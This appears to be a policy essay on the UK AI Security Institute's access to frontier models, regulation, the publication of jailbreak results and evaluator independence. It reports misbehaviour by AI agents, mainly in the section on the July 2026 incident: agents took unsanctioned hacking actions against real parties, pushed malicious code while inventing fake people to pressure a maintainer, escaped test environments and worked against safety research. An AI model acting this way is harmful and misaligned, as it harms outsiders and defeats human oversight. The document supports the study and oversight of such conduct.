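On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher summarised the reversal as covering unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even if the report is right, the companies are allowed to share their models but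 not required to.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Neither figure measures how long AISI went without any particular model.

Some evidence suggests that access has resumed, at least with OpenAI. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December, reports tests on a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI ran the tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. Because the tests measured what the model could do without those safeguards,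 they do not show how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, two weeks before AISI published its results, so the testing could have taken place before or after the model's release.

The institute's access to Anthropic's models is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November, about a month after the reported reversal. The September trouble began with a Mythos model, so early access to Mythos 5.2 would be much better evidence of a full recovery than a test of OpenAI's model.

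Critics said in 2024 that companies might not keep their word. In 2026 a company that had worked with AISI for years stopped sharing its most sensitive model, apparently to satisfy its own government. This problem is harder because Britain can do little to remove the cause. American officials will naturally want to be the first to see a model that can find weaknesses in American computer systems. Being an ally did not exempt Britain, even though Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, had told CEPA that summer that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust".

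### Should Parliament give someone the power?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that voluntary testing was like letting a drug company set the standards for its own trials, with nobody able to refuse approval. It wanted AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to obtain models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it identified harm. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, as Business Quarter noted in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

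Narayan defended the existing system on the grounds that it worked. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, Narayan noted that AISI already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, but did not rule out legislation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported the evidence in August. The argument was reasonable in July but looked weaker once Mythos 5.1 came out. However, if the *Telegraph* is right about the lobbying, a minister restored access within weeks, faster than any bill would have passed.

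Other sceptics do not oppose a law but object to giving AISI the powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow bill on frontier AI safety, but warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The dedicated regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes could meet much of that objection, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

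By October Narayan was preparing a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, it would accompany an amendment requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The amendment would not give AISI access to any models. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement that would include independent checks on AI. The Prime Minister's Office published his speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

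The voluntary arrangement is more defensible than its critics might allow, because a British law would have done little about the two clearest lapses of 2026. In June, Anthropic could not have supplied Fable 5 to foreign testers without breaking American law, unless it had an exemption. In September, Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain at all, so a threat to keep it off the British market would have had no effect. A law would have been more effective for models that companies want to sell everywhere, such as Opus 5.5. It would also be the obvious remedy if a developer lost interest in cooperating, as several seem to have done in 2024.

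An agreement that Washington accepted could deal with the American problem directly, but it would be hard to get. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and a G20 agreement would take until 2027 at the earliest. A British law and an international agreement solve different problems, so waiting for one is a weak reason to delay the other.

### Would compulsion bring the same cooperation?

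The European Union has already chosen legal powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

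eWeek observed that a British law granting such powers would have to settle whether tests cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. The wider scope is essential for testing safeguards, since some of the flaws AISI found at OpenAI in 2025 were in the product around the model. The EU partly addressed this question with an amendment in July 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), it clarified that the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both the model and the system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

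These powers are four months old, so it is too early to compare their results with AISI's. Their first serious test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

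A law can require a company to hand over a model, an unprotected version of it and a set of documents by a certain date. It would be harder to require what made AISI's work in 2025 so productive, such as daily conversations with engineers, early prototypes and candid lists of known weaknesses. A company that expected a fine for each weakness would probably route its conversations with AISI through lawyers.

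Yet compulsion and cooperation coexist in other industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that drug companies work with their regulators on how to measure whether a treatment succeeds, even though the regulator decides whether to approve it. A legal minimum might even help a willing developer, which could cite it when a rival released a model without waiting for tests. After its experience in June, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

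The June controls also suggest that any such law needs a threshold for action. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify intervening. If its account is right, the United States withdrew a model worldwide over a capability that several weaker models already had. A British regulator with the power to block releases could make the same mistake, and would depend on AISI's technical judgement to avoid it.

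Even if AISI never becomes a regulator, that dependence creates a problem. Developers would have reason to treat AISI's testers as inspectors and tell them less if AISI had to pass every weakness to the regulator. But if AISI could keep findings private, the regulator might not learn of a dangerous flaw until after the model's release.

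## What is published and how independent the testing is

The public knows even less about a dangerous flaw than a regulator would. AISI states that its Trends Report is meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. The report pools most results and does not name the systems in its safeguard tests. A bank choosing between two chatbots can learn from AISI's work that some recent systems are much harder to jailbreak than others, but not which ones.

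Nothing about the work itself requires anonymity, since AISI names models in other kinds of research and once named them in its safeguard results too. It has published evaluations of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to the business magazine Raconteur, AISI's 2024 safeguard evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified several ways to jailbreak the model.

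Most of what outsiders know about a particular product's safeguards comes from the company that sells it. The GPT-5.5 result is a partial exception, because it includes a named model, a type of misuse and a figure of six hours. But OpenAI released that result in its system card, and it published no exact figure for the next model, GPT-5.6.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how far outsiders can check system cards in general. It compares the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depend on internal testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The researchers did not test the models, so they cannot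 say whether any of those results is wrong. Jailbreak results are even harder to reproduce because the method itself is secret.

Simula's researchers also criticised the card's emphasis. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic published this finding under a headline that the researchers considered reassuring. The finding concerns the model's conduct rather than its safeguards, but developers can also decide how prominently to report AISI's jailbreak results and what to put around them. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic as more informative than either on some points.

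### Why results stay private

AISI says it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can replicate its work, since anyone could reuse a published jailbreak, but it is a poor reason to hide a model's name. Naming the weakest model might send some attackers to it, but FAR.AI has already published results that name the models, with a price attached, and anyone can try several chatbots in an afternoon.

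Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a separate reason for withholding information, which is that some details of its safety work, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. This partly answers the complaint that companies describe their repairs too vaguely, because a competitor could copy a new classifier design and an attacker could study it. The reason applies much less to the number of hours a finished product withstood attack, which might embarrass the company but reveals almost nothing about how the product works.

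AISI may also withhold information to protect its access. It has not given this as a reason, but it can test only what developers agree to provide, and a company that came last in a public ranking might provide less next time. Of the reasons for secrecy, this one best explains why customers cannot learn which products are weak. It has some merit, since an anonymous finding that leads to a fix may do more good than one that names the company and ends its cooperation. However, it gives the companies being tested some influence over what the public learns, and the public cannot judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile without knowing what AISI left out.

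None of this is a good reason to keep secret whether a repair worked. Attackers already assume they can break the system somehow, so they would gain little from learning that AISI had retested it.

### What AISI could publish safely

AISI could publish a short record of each safeguard test, listing the model and version, the type of misuse, the expert time, the testers' special access, and whether anyone attacked the system again after the fix. It could delay publication until the developer had reasonable time to make repairs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 already contains most of this, including an admission that AISI could not check the final configuration, and Anthropic published similar details for Fable 5. There is no sign that either disclosure helped an attacker.

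The main risk is that people would misread the numbers. AISI warned against comparing Fable 5's time with other models' times, and a list of hours would encourage people to do that. A company might also tune its defences to AISI's usual methods to get a better figure. But AISI could avoid much of this by stating the length and conditions of each test, or by giving broad bands such as "under an hour" and "several days".

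When details must stay secret, someone who has seen them can say whether the secrecy is reasonable. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and judged the redactions by stated criteria, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons. AISI could do something similar by adding a sentence to each system card on whether the developer had described AISI's findings fairly. This would reveal nothing about the attack, though some developers might object.

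### Who pays, who chooses and who can object

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, argued that AI companies should not assess their own systems, because they have an interest in passing their own tests. AISI argued in 2024 that a state body can also draw on national security information that private evaluators lack.

AISI is about as financially independent as an evaluator can be. The public pays for it, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes it as part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded pooled or government funding would be better.

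Even nonprofits have financial ties to the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the American research lab received 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. Transluce accepted the money as unrestricted donations and gives no funder editorial control, but 38% of its revenue came from employees of companies it might evaluate.

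AISI only partly controls what it tests. It designs its own attacks, and in its first year it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. But it depends on developers for pre-release versions, and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI also supplied the malicious queries that AISI tried to get the model to answer. A developer could choose queries that its safeguards handled well. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and AISI's jailbreak worked on all the queries it supplied.

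It is unclear how far developers can edit or block what AISI publishes about their products. AISI's future access depends on the developers and, as the events of September showed, on the American government.

Research partnerships bring AISI closer to the companies it tests. In December 2025 it expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement. Its partnership with Microsoft covers safeguard testing, as well as research on dangerous capabilities and society's resilience to AI. AISI has also worked with Anthropic to study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Joint projects give AISI's researchers expertise and useful contacts, but also make them reluctant to embarrass the people they work with at these companies.

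There is little sign that AISI has become lenient with developers. It published the unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of the model's launch. But leniency in its safeguard results would be hard to spot, because outsiders usually don't know which model a result concerns.

Another objection concerns the government's own interests. In February 2025 the institute changed its name and announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She argued that these systems need independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

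AISI reports breaking the safeguards of every system it has tested, so its results have hardly favoured developers. But Khlaaf is right that public funding does not make a tester disinterested. A government that wants to use these models for defence is a customer as well as a tester. Cutting AISI off from industry completely would hurt its work, because its most productive work in 2025 relied on close contact with the developers' engineers. It may be enough to make decisions about what to publish independent, and let the testers keep working with the companies.

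### What other evaluators may publish

In late 2026 AI companies began letting private evaluators work inside their offices. The parties have been fairly open about the terms, which were hard to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets.

Two days after that story, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

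That exception can cover a lot of important evidence, as an assessment from the following month showed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

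*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asked whether Anthropic's scheme would create meaningful oversight. The first result suggests that it can, even with heavy redaction, because an outsider corrected a misleading impression without publishing the confidential evidence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

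OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including anything it learns about the newest systems before their release.

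In return, Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot covering six staff, which includes a similar right to explain the limits of the work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the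 relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

AISI's funding is more independent than Transluce's or Accenture's, and in 2025 its testers had unusually deep access to safeguards. It could usefully borrow from the newer arrangements the right to tell the public when a company has refused a request or cut something from its findings. If AISI already has this right, it could use it more often.

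### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to decide how much to disclose about a failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* concerns capability tests in which AI agents attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to find out how much they could do, so the results do not measure how well the safeguards on public models work.

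On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They then found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The first was on 25 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

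Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

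AISI accepted part of the blame because it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no system designed to monitor the tests in real time. Some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within the rules. But the agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed without doing so.

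Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, put more weight on the human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. It had already told GitHub, where the agents had been most active, and contacted other people affected. It named the models, counted the actions for each and listed its own mistakes, far more than it usually discloses about a safeguard test. But Stokel-Walker reported that AISI declined interviews and that the government did not make its staff available.

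AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work, having tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designed its tests. The pause overlapped with the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so AISI could not have run those evaluations on the model at the time, even if Anthropic had supplied it.

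Later in October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. AISI disagreed publicly with Anthropic even though it needed the company's cooperation and Anthropic had withheld a model from it only weeks earlier.

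AISI conducted the investigation itself. In August it said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and was working out the scope, but by late October it had posted only its own follow-up. METR is a sensible choice because it has the expertise and does not answer to the British government. It also now has staff working inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, the two companies whose models were involved.
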